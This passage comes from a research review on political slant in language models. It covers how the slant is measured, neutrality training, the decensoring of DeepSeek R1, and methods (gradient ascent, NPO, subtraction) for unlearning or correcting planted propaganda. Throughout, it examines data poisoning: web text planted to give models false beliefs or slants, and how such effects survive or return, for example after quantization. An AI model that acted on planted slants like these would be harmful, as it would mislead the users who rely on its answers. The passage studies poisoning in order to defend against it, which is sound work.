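Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a version that took less compute and tested cognitive biases, such as a model's tendency to change its answer when someone rephrases the same choice. They fine-tuned two existing base models on each of two instruction datasets and compared the results on 32 biases. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data, so pretraining mattered more. Bhatia and colleagues used a similar design for political stances and found that the fine-tuning data largely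 determined which stances the models took. Fine-tuning may change political stances more easily than cognitive biases. In both experiments, though, the base models differed in many ways besides their political text.

Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive to pretrain the same model on different corpora. Tice and colleagues have since done this with 6.9-billion-parameter models and text about AI systems, so the full experiment is feasible with political text at that size. Waight and colleagues came closest to it with their experiment on scripted Chinese news, which varied both the text and the language of the post-training examples.

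Bladon and Bent recommend saving the model after every training stage, which would show when a slant appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options in Olmo models this way. The preference appeared suddenly at DPO in one model but never appeared in a related model that went through the same stages, probably because the second model's DPO data compared reasoning rather than chat answers. The content of the data seems to matter more than the training method.

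If post-training determines almost all of a finished assistant's political slant, someone who controls only web text could do little to change it directly. They might still influence it indirectly, since developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones. Liu and colleagues found that a model's political preferences passed to a second model trained on its output, even when that output contained no explicit opinion questions. If the training text determines the slant instead, a large enough campaign could give many developers' models the same slant, and each developer would have to find it and train against it.

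The evidence so far suggests that the source of political slant varies by subject. Post-training data contains many examples about abortion or immigration, and they can easily outweigh a campaign's articles. But only about 2.5% of the documents in Olmo's post-training data take a political side, and their most common subjects include the US federal government, climate protection and relations with China. An outsider probably has the best chance of planting a slant on the politics of a small country or a dispute that few people ask about, where the developer has no examples and the model has little besides web text to learn from.

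## What training for political neutrality changes

If planted text makes a model say that California is larger than Texas, the correction is obvious. But no fact settles whether abortion should be legal, so a developer who wants to train away a model's slant on a political question like this first has to decide what an unslanted answer looks like. Developers and researchers have defined this differently.

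### Definitions of a neutral answer

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) treats bias as a set of faults in individual answers. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

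- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions produced the most bias. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers every conversation, including those about cooking and programming, so it is a poor measure of bias in political ones.

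Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares answers in pairs instead. One prompt might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. The model is even-handed if it helps with both and gives them similar depth and evidence. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Anthropic published the test, which let Phan, Kim and colleagues run it on newer models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

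| Developer | Anthropic's results, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 82% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Not tested |

The graders and settings differed between the two columns, so the columns don't show a trend. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, more than the 85% agreement between human graders. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user asked.

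A paired test measures symmetry, so a model that wrote two equally persuasive and equally false essays would get a perfect score. Both companies also tested mainly American politics in English. Fortune (2026) contrasts Claude's high score with Waight and colleagues' evidence that Chinese state media influence Western models. Both findings can be true, since a model can treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still favour the Chinese government when asked in Chinese.

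In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of as much as possible, and equally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. They consider only answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|.

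They recruited 7,434 Americans, asked for their positions on contested issues such as gun control, and had them rate answers to questions based on real Reddit posts. The participants did not know which model had written each answer. The table shows average approval across 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
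| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The two-paragraph format came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, participants approved of it only slightly less than an answer that took their side, though conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion. Some participants objected to any mention of the other side.

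Stray and colleagues chose questions about values and left factual disputes for later work. Approval from both sides is a riskier guide to facts than to values. If a campaign had convinced half of a country that a secret laboratory exists, an answer that pleased both halves might have to avoid saying whether it does. The researchers expect that having to satisfy both sides will encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

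### Forced choices and open questions

Many studies that find a left lean in chatbots use quizzes such as the Political Compass, which require the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Tam points out that this format prevents a balanced answer. A chatbot asked whether the government should regulate corporations more would normally give the arguments on both sides, but on the quiz it has to pick one side.

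A quiz can also exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model gives the progressive option a probability of 55% on every item. If the researcher always records the more probable option, the model will look progressive on 100% of items, although its answers to open-ended questions might show no lean.

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may therefore come from the question format. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Stray and colleagues used open questions and still found that liberals liked four of the five default answers better than conservatives did. But the lean was mild. The gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.12 for GPT's default answers, compared with 0.28 for its deliberately liberal ones.

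Open questions show what most users will read, but forced-choice questions are better for detecting a slant that training has only hidden, because the model has to pick a side.

### Partisan structure behind balanced answers

To find out what happens to partisan associations inside a model when its answers become balanced, Tam compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. At each of its 32 layers, Llama represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. In earlier work, Tam had run 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the chat model and trained a probe to predict each author's party from these numbers. The probe is a direction ω in the space of possible values of h, and it gives any text a partisan score:

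s = h · ω

Positive scores mean the text resembles Republican tweets, and negative scores mean it resembles Democratic ones. At layer 18, the probe scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

Tam then gave both versions of the model 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model's scores ranged from −0.500, for a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, to 1.253, for a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation. It continued each sentence in that organisation's own voice. The chat model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, a spread less than a quarter as wide. Its answers were also balanced. For example, the base model predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster, while the chat model described the proposal neutrally.

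The chat model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, even though its answers did not read as Republican. Tam investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ + b

The dictionary had 32,768 directions dᵢ, called features, of which at most 64 were active at a time. Because the partisan score is a dot product, it splits into contributions from the constant b, the features and the error. The constant contributed 0.114 of the 0.169 and reflects only where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale. The features contributed 0.041, mostly through one that is active on formal writing with numbered points, a style more common in the Republican tweets. The remaining 0.014 was error. The apparent Republican lean therefore came mostly from the way it was measured and from the chat model's writing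 style.

Tam read the tweets that activated the most informative features and identified five features with clear political content, including attacks on Joe Biden and progressive advocacy. These five were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model but on none in the chat model.

In the steering test, Tam added a multiple of one feature's direction to h while the model was writing. Adding a large multiple of the anti-Biden feature's direction made the base model call federal diversity programmes a joke. The chat model kept describing what the programmes are for after the same addition. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text the model writes.

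"Severs" is probably too strong. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the chat model along the whole partisan direction, instead of a single feature, reversed its stance on some questions, though not always in the expected way. Tam also notes that steering moved the partisan score equally in both versions, but adding αd to h changes the score by α(d · ω) in any model, so the equal shift is not evidence about what post-training preserved.

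Another weakness of the comparison is that Tam trained the probe on the chat model and then applied it to the base model, whose internal activity is organised differently. Tam warns that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning. The base model's text does fit its most extreme scores, but showing that the same partisan direction existed before post-training would require a probe trained on the base model. Tam also studied only one model, which is small by current standards.

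The partisan direction would matter less even if the result held for every model. Any model that knows American politics can tell the two parties' tweets apart, including one trained on a perfectly balanced corpus. Finding this ability with a probe shows that the model knows about politics, but doesn't show that it favors a party.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, trained a model directly for consistency to reduce covert slant, such as adding caveats to only one side's arguments. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it gave a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a general attack and offered to criticise particular movements or practices.

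They trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad a particular policy or person is, and the reward was higher for direct, substantive answers. The other half simply asked about a political topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, and also judged where Qwen's answer fell between them. The reward was a product:

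reward = balance × helpfulness

The reward was a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The balance score was 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slightly slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The helpfulness score was 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced, substantive answer earned 12, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a substantive but strongly slanted one 3. Without the helpfulness score, the model could have earned the full reward with balanced but evasive answers.

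To measure the result, the researchers asked the model to praise and criticize each subject in 50 pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A different judge, GPT-5.5, scored how similarly the model treated the two subjects in each pair and how helpful each answer was.

| Model | Similar treatment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
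| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

Training removed about half of the measured slant. The model scored 79.1 points below perfect before training and 38.5 points below afterward. With three other models as judges, the reduction was between 31% and 48%. Training also worked better than instructions. Anthropic's system prompt, which gives Claude standing instructions to be even-handed, made Claude treat the two sides more similarly but made its answers less helpful by about the same amount.

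Phan and colleagues call the second column "helpfulness consistency", but it is an average over all answers, so a model that helped only one side would score the same as one that half-helped both. This matters less near the top of the scale, since an average of 95.1% means neither side scored below 90.2%.

The training carried over to tests quite unlike the training prompts. Qwen's score on Anthropic's paired test rose from 82% to 98%. The researchers also asked Qwen to choose between outcomes that affect different groups of people. Its choices implied that it valued people of other political orientations differently from moderates, typically by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards.

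When Qwen had to choose between pairs of US policies, it stayed on the left after the training. Its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at +9.7. Its open answers became far more balanced than its forced choices, so the difference between formats described above also appears within a single model.

These tests show that the effect extends to new kinds of question. They do not show whether it extends to new political conflicts, because the training topics and the 50 test pairs both come from American and other Western politics. The researchers expect other countries to need their own topics and lists of bias techniques.

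The main drawback is that Qwen became more willing to write one-sided text. Its refusal rate on Anthropic's test fell from 4% to zero. Phan and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a model that argues readily for any side would also be useful to an influence operation. Anthropic's aims conflict here, because it wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints but also trains Claude not to write political propaganda.

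A more serious problem for planted falsehoods is that the reward treats the midpoint between two slanted answers as correct. This is reasonable for gun control, but if one of the answers contained a false story about a Ukrainian laboratory, training towards the midpoint could move an accurate model towards the falsehood. Its answers would then resemble the "conflicting reports" answers in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, which look neutral but still spread the story. The researchers behind the neutrality training argue that it leaves consensus positions alone, but this depends on a language model that selects the topics.

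### Neutrality in other languages

Training for neutrality in English may not make a model equally neutral in Thai or Arabic. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chat models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of language and topic, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a small classifier to separate the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1. The scores therefore measure a model's neutral passages relative to its own passages for and against the position.

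The language of the prompt, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, compared with 12% for all effects involving the choice of model. The pattern was similar across models from different developers. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer could not fix the problem with one adjustment per language.

The effect is smaller than these percentages suggest. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and the rest came from differences between the ten prompts within each combination. Some of the language effect may also come from translation. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. The experiment still shows that an even-handedness score in English is weak evidence about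 other languages, but it can't show where the differences came from because the models' training data is not public.

### Reversing Chinese censorship in DeepSeek R1

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried to reverse an existing slant in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. R1 either refused questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or answered them with official positions.

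DeepSeek seems to have introduced much of this censorship late in development. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, and found that V3 censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them. But results that China Media Project (2025) took from the testing site SpeechMap.ai also suggest that censorship increased after V3. On 50 sensitive questions in Chinese, V3 gave complete answers 52% of the time, R1 30%, and an R1 update from May 2025 only 2%. The update was much more open in English.

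According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a multilingual classifier to detect questions about them, and collected 40,000 user prompts. It then post-trained R1 on factual answers and released the result as R1 1776. In an example reported by eWeek, someone asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776's answer analysed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation. Perplexity's *R1 1776* calls the model unbiased, based on a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples that measured evasive and sanitised answers.

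In the main independent test, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss in English or Chinese. At full precision, the model refused none of the politically sensitive topics, but when they quantized it to 8 bits, it refused ten groups of them, including Tiananmen Square. Perplexity had been serving the 8-bit version to paying customers and fixed the problem in April 2025.

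A plausible explanation is that 8-bit storage rounds each weight to one of at most 256 levels. If post-training changed a weight by much less than the gap between levels, the old and new values usually round to the same level, and the change is lost. Correcting a large model often takes only small changes to many weights, so rounding can undo the correction while leaving the model's general abilities almost intact.

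Censorship also involves more than refusals, as Rager and colleagues acknowledge. A model can answer every question and still repeat the official line. In February 2025, China Media Project tested an earlier "uncensored" version of R1, not made by Perplexity, and found that in Chinese it still treated the government as the only reliable source on China.

There is much less evidence about slant in R1 1776. The user iliang asked the model in Chinese whether Taiwan is a country and posted the exchange on its discussion page under the title *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*. The model's written reasoning included plans both to be unbiased and to conform to the Chinese government's position, and its answer followed that position. Another user replied that the answer was not clearly wrong. One exchange can't show how common such answers are, but it suggests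 that the model's answers in Chinese need a proper test.

The result of that test would depend heavily on its language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that the original R1's anti-American slant was most common in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. It was about half as common in Traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and nearly absent in English. An English test of R1 1776 could therefore find almost no slant even if Perplexity had removed none.

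### Which standards of removal these results meet

Llama's chat version meets the first standard, a change in ordinary answers, on Tam's American prompts. Qwen partly meets it, since about half of the measured slant remained. R1 1776 meets it for refusals when run at full precision, but nobody has shown whether it meets it for slant.

The second standard is that nobody can easily bring the old behaviour back. R1 1776 failed it because rounding the model's weights restored the censorship, though nobody intended that. Llama stopped being neutral when Tam pushed it along the full partisan direction, which only someone with access to the weights can do. Phan and colleagues tested Qwen in single exchanges, so their results don't show whether it would stay balanced through a long conversation with a partisan user or after further training.

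None of these methods is designed to meet the third standard, which is to match a model trained without the unwanted text. Neutrality training may move a model further from that standard, because a model trained without the text can itself be slanted. Even a perfectly even-handed model could repeat a planted story as one side of a debate, whereas a model that had never trained on the story would not mention it.

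## Unlearning when the planted documents are known

Unlearning, unlike neutrality training, is meant to produce a model that matches one retrained without the planted text. This is easiest when the developer has every planted document, for instance from the copies that foreign agents registered under US law must file. But even the full set of documents contains only the false claims, and the developer also wants the model to give the true answers again.

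### Gradient ascent and its variants

Most unlearning methods run ordinary training in reverse. Training makes a document more probable, and gradient ascent changes the weights in the opposite direction to make it less probable. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to text y after text x, and let E_F be an average over the forget set F. Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y | x)]

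The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this training has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models soon lose their general abilities and produce gibberish. They attribute this to the training steps, which don't shrink even after the unwanted text has become very improbable.

One remedy is a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text, the retain set R:

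L(θ) = E_F[log π_θ(y | x)] + λ · E_R[KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

KL is the same divergence as in preference training, π_ref is the model before unlearning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use only a sample of the remaining training data as the retain set, because going through all of it would take about as much compute as retraining. The penalty therefore does little to protect knowledge that the sample does not cover.

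Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the first term instead. Zhang and Lin's team started from DPO and dropped the preferred answer from each pair:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · E_F[log σ(−β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))]

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Let r = π_θ / π_ref, the unwanted text's current probability divided by its original one. For each example, an NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by

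w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If β is 1, NPO slows down by itself, because w falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as before and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. If β is close to 0, w stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

### What happens to the true answer

None of these formulas contains the true answer. Suppose planted text has taught a model that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Suppose also, for simplicity, that training directly adjusts a score for each possible answer, and that higher scores mean higher probabilities. If the planted answer has probability p, a gradient ascent step of size η lowers its score by η(1 − p) and raises every other answer's score by η times that answer's probability. The most probable of the other answers therefore gains the most, whether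 or not it is true.

The result depends on how much of the original knowledge is left. These invented figures show two cases, before and after ascent has pushed the planted answer down to almost nothing:

| Answer | Truth in second place, before | After | Truth in third place, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 80% | About 0% | 80% | About 0% |
| True | 15% | At least 75% | 5% | At most 25% |
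| Another wrong answer | 5% | At most 25% | 15% | At least 75% |

The truth returns in the first case, but in the second a different falsehood replaces the planted one. NPO would give the same result for a single fact, because it only changes the size of the steps. If NPO restores more knowledge in practice, that is probably because it does less damage to the rest of the model while the probability of the planted answer falls.

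### RESTOR

In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning brings back what a model used to know. They took 1,051 facts about 50 people, such as birthplaces and occupations, from the database Wikidata. The base version of Llama 3 8B correctly answered 65.84% of questions about these facts. They then had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared about 60 times, which implies roughly 250 distinct false facts.

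The researchers continued the model's pretraining on these passages, then used the same passages as the forget set for unlearning. The retain set was general web text, so no method had access to the correct facts. They compared gradient ascent, NPO and a method they call KL. Unlike the penalty above, their KL method *maximises* the divergence between the new model's predictions and the corrupted model's on the forget set.

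They also varied how much unrelated text surrounded the false facts. Each passage included 5k true facts about topics such as countries and historic buildings, with k between 0 and 5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The clean model scored 65.84%.

| k | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 1 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
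| 2 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 3 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 4 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
| 5 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

Gradient ascent made the model less accurate in every case, and KL helped slightly at best. NPO brought accuracy to within about three points of the clean model's. A breakdown for k = 4 shows why. Its first three columns cover facts that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, and the last column covers facts that both got right.

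| Method | True answer restored | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% | 26.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% | 32.1% |

All three methods removed most of the wrong answers that the corruption had caused, so they would have scored about the same on a test that measured only whether the model still repeated the planted claims. But gradient ascent usually replaced a planted answer with another wrong one, and it also eliminated a third of the correct answers that had survived the corruption.

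NPO's overall accuracy overstates how much it restored. Even under the most favourable assumption about how the two groups of facts overlap, the restored and surviving answers add up to less than 59% of the questions, but NPO scored 63.41%. At least 4.5 points must therefore come from questions that the clean model got wrong, so two models can score about the same while answering somewhat different questions correctly.

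NPO worked best on the kinds of facts that the clean model had reliably gotten right, such as people's citizenship and languages. It mostly failed to restore causes of death and awards, on which the clean model had been less reliable. This fits the example above, in which the correct answer returns if it is still the strongest alternative. It is also a problem for correcting propaganda, because planted claims take hold most easily where the model had learned little that could be restored.

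### How far the NPO result holds

With Mistral 7B in place of Llama, NPO raised accuracy from 35.03% to 42.47%, less than half of the way back to the clean model's 51.95%. Gradient ascent again lowered accuracy further. But when GPT-4 wrote the passages from different instructions, gradient ascent and KL both recovered much of the lost accuracy, so their failure in the main experiment depends partly on the text of the passages.

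None of the three methods worked against a broader kind of corruption. The researchers took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five people, so the training text placed these people in hundreds of unrelated lives and events. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and the best method raised it only to 32.41%. A campaign that attaches many kinds of false associations to one politician or country may be closer to this than to a list of 250 wrong facts.

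A follow-up with the same lead author found much weaker results for NPO. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, repeated the test with newer models and proposed a method that uses a checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved before it met the planted text. They fine-tune this old copy on the forget set and subtract the resulting change from the current model:

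θ_new = θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the old copy, θ₁ is that copy after training on the forget set, and α sets how much to subtract. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | NPO | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 64.80 | 44.31 | 48.45 | 63.95 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49.76 | 37.60 | 34.73 | 47.80 |

NPO recovered about a fifth of the loss in one model and made the other worse, whereas in the original study it recovered nearly all of the loss. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the researchers were comparing NPO with their own method and the two studies used different models and software. Even so, a developer could not count on near-complete recovery.

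### When planted text shares its content with ordinary text

In RESTOR, the corruption did more damage when the passages mixed false facts with unrelated text. The model's accuracy fell by 4 points when it was trained on passages with only false facts, and by 21 points when it was trained on those with the most unrelated text. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the model learned the false facts more effectively from the longer and more varied passages.

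The unrelated text also interfered with the correction. When the researchers used a forget set with only the false facts, KL's accuracy at k = 4 rose from 41.95% to 57.67% and gradient ascent's from 35.29% to 47.51%, while NPO's fell slightly, from 63.41% to 60.48%. Gradient ascent on the full passages also makes the model less likely to produce true statements, such as that Indonesia belongs to the United Nations. Real propaganda articles also mix true and false statements, so a developer would do better to isolate the false ones first. That requires a human or automated fact-checker, which will often have the correct answer as well.

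Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, give a more general reason for the failures. Gradient ascent treats the forget set and the remaining data as separate, so that a developer can make the model worse on one and keep it good on the other. If the two resemble each other, a model retrained without the forget set would still do well on it. When the forget set F is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model's accuracy on it, Acc_F, must be close to its accuracy on new data, Acc_T:

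P(|Acc_T − Acc_F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

For 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that forces errors on such a set moves the model away from the retrained model.

The researchers also proved that this can happen with forget sets that are not random. In logistic regression, a simple statistical model, correlations between the two sets can make gradient ascent end on the opposite side of the original model from the retrained one. Every step then makes the result worse, so stopping early doesn't help. In a similar case in RESTOR, light corruption left Llama's accuracy at 62.15%, and gradient ascent then cut it to 36.16%.

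In experiments with image classifiers, gradient ascent usually either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs seemed to succeed on small forget sets, but only with a well-chosen step size and stopping point. A developer has no retrained model to compare against when deciding when to stop. The researchers did not test language models or NPO. NPO slows down before it does as much damage, but where it slows depends on β and the training settings, and its formula does not include the probability that a retrained model would assign to the planted documents.

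Most sentences in a propaganda article use ordinary grammar and real names and places, although the article is not a random sample of the web. A model not trained on the article would predict most of these sentences nearly as well as one that was.

### Recent corruption and content from pretraining

RESTOR's planted text was the last thing the model trained on, and it changed only a small add-on to the model. The researchers used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them:

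W = W₀ + BA

The researchers used the same kind of adapter for unlearning so that both stages would change the same weights. W₀ therefore still held the clean model's knowledge, and subtracting BA would have restored that model exactly. A developer whose model picked up planted text in pretraining has no such clean weights to return to, and much of what the model learned later built on the true and false statements together.

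The subtraction method is similarly limited because it needs a checkpoint that predates the planted text. The checkpoint doesn't have to be recent. In OLMo, the method raised accuracy to 45.67% using one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier. But developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, which scatters a campaign's articles throughout pretraining and leaves no useful checkpoint free of them. The method is better suited to text that entered at a known later stage, such as midtraining or fine-tuning.

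RESTOR may be harder in one respect because of when the planted text was added. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then tried to unlearn one of them, a set of refusals to harmful requests. The models usually unlearned it most slowly when it had come last. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one round of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when they had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. Older planted text might therefore be easier to suppress, but the truth wouldn't necessarily be easier to restore. The experiment also varied only the order of fine-tuning datasets and didn't test text planted in pretraining.

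The order of training also limits what a developer can achieve with the forget set alone. For linear regression, Yu and colleagues show that if two models trained on the same data in different orders start with weights that differ by Δ₀, then after t steps of gradient ascent they differ by

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀

I is the identity matrix, and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. The difference grows exponentially in the directions that the forget set covers, so after enough steps at most one of the two models can still be close to the retrained one. The proof does not cover methods that also use a retain set, but it shows that some methods can fail even with a complete list of the planted documents.

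### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, gradient ascent and NPO count as suppression rather than unlearning, because they only lower the probability of chosen text.

*Revisiting the Past* supports the distinction. The researchers trained OLMo on facts about 200 invented authors and then had it unlearn a tenth of them. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, did best on the usual test, with the model avoiding the original answers 92% of the time. But it did worst in the comparison with a retrained model. Its answers were the closest match to the retrained model's only 8% of the time, often because it refused to answer, while the best version of the subtraction method reached 45%.

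Direct questions can also fail to reveal knowledge that remains after unlearning. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods and found that the models' middle layers tended to retain the facts the models were meant to forget. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for most of the models it covers, questions that require combining several facts recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge than direct questions.

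One can reasonably object to the stricter use of "unlearning", because many developers only need a model to stop saying something, and few can afford to retrain a large model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is useful and ask only that researchers call it suppression. Where retraining is too expensive, they accept a substitute such as the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the unwanted data, which is close to what RESTOR used. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if qualifiers made clear what each method guarantees.

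The distinction matters for propaganda because the public cannot inspect the weights. If a company announced that its model had unlearned the Pravda network, it would seem to promise that the network no longer influenced the model, when it might only have made the model less likely to produce some sentences.

### Teaching the correct fact

A developer who knows the truth can train the model on it directly. In the simplified model above, one step of ordinary training on the true answer raises that answer's score by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. If the planted answer has 80% and the truth 5%, the truth's score rises by 0.95η and the planted answer's falls by 0.80η. Training on the truth therefore also suppresses the planted answer, whereas training only against the planted answer may just promote another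 wrong one.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained small models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then compared ways to correct them. Further training on clean text that didn't mention the affected countries didn't help. In one set of runs, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries made the models favour the correct capital in at least 96% of comparisons.

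They then tested whether the models could use the corrected facts, in a game with eight cities on cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks a card from its answers. The results depended on how the researchers had planted the falsehoods:

| Planted statements | Correct capital favoured after correction | Correct card after correction |
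|---|---|---|
| Replaced all the true ones | 96.4–100% | 10.8% |
| Added alongside the true ones | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Chance is 12.5%, and clean models given the same extra training as those in the first row picked the right card 88.4% of the time. The models in the first row rarely went back to the planted capital, choosing it in only 25 of 825 cases. Their yes-or-no answers became almost random, so the correction damaged an ability they still had beforehand.

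The second row is a better guide to propaganda on the web, where planted text usually appears alongside accurate text. In that row, most of the ability survived, and poisoned models did not do consistently worse than clean ones. Both rows come from three runs of a single 1.5-billion-parameter model. Clean Llama and Gemma models also played worse after the extra training, so not all of the damage is due to the planted text. A developer should still test a correction on tasks that use the fact as well as on direct questions.

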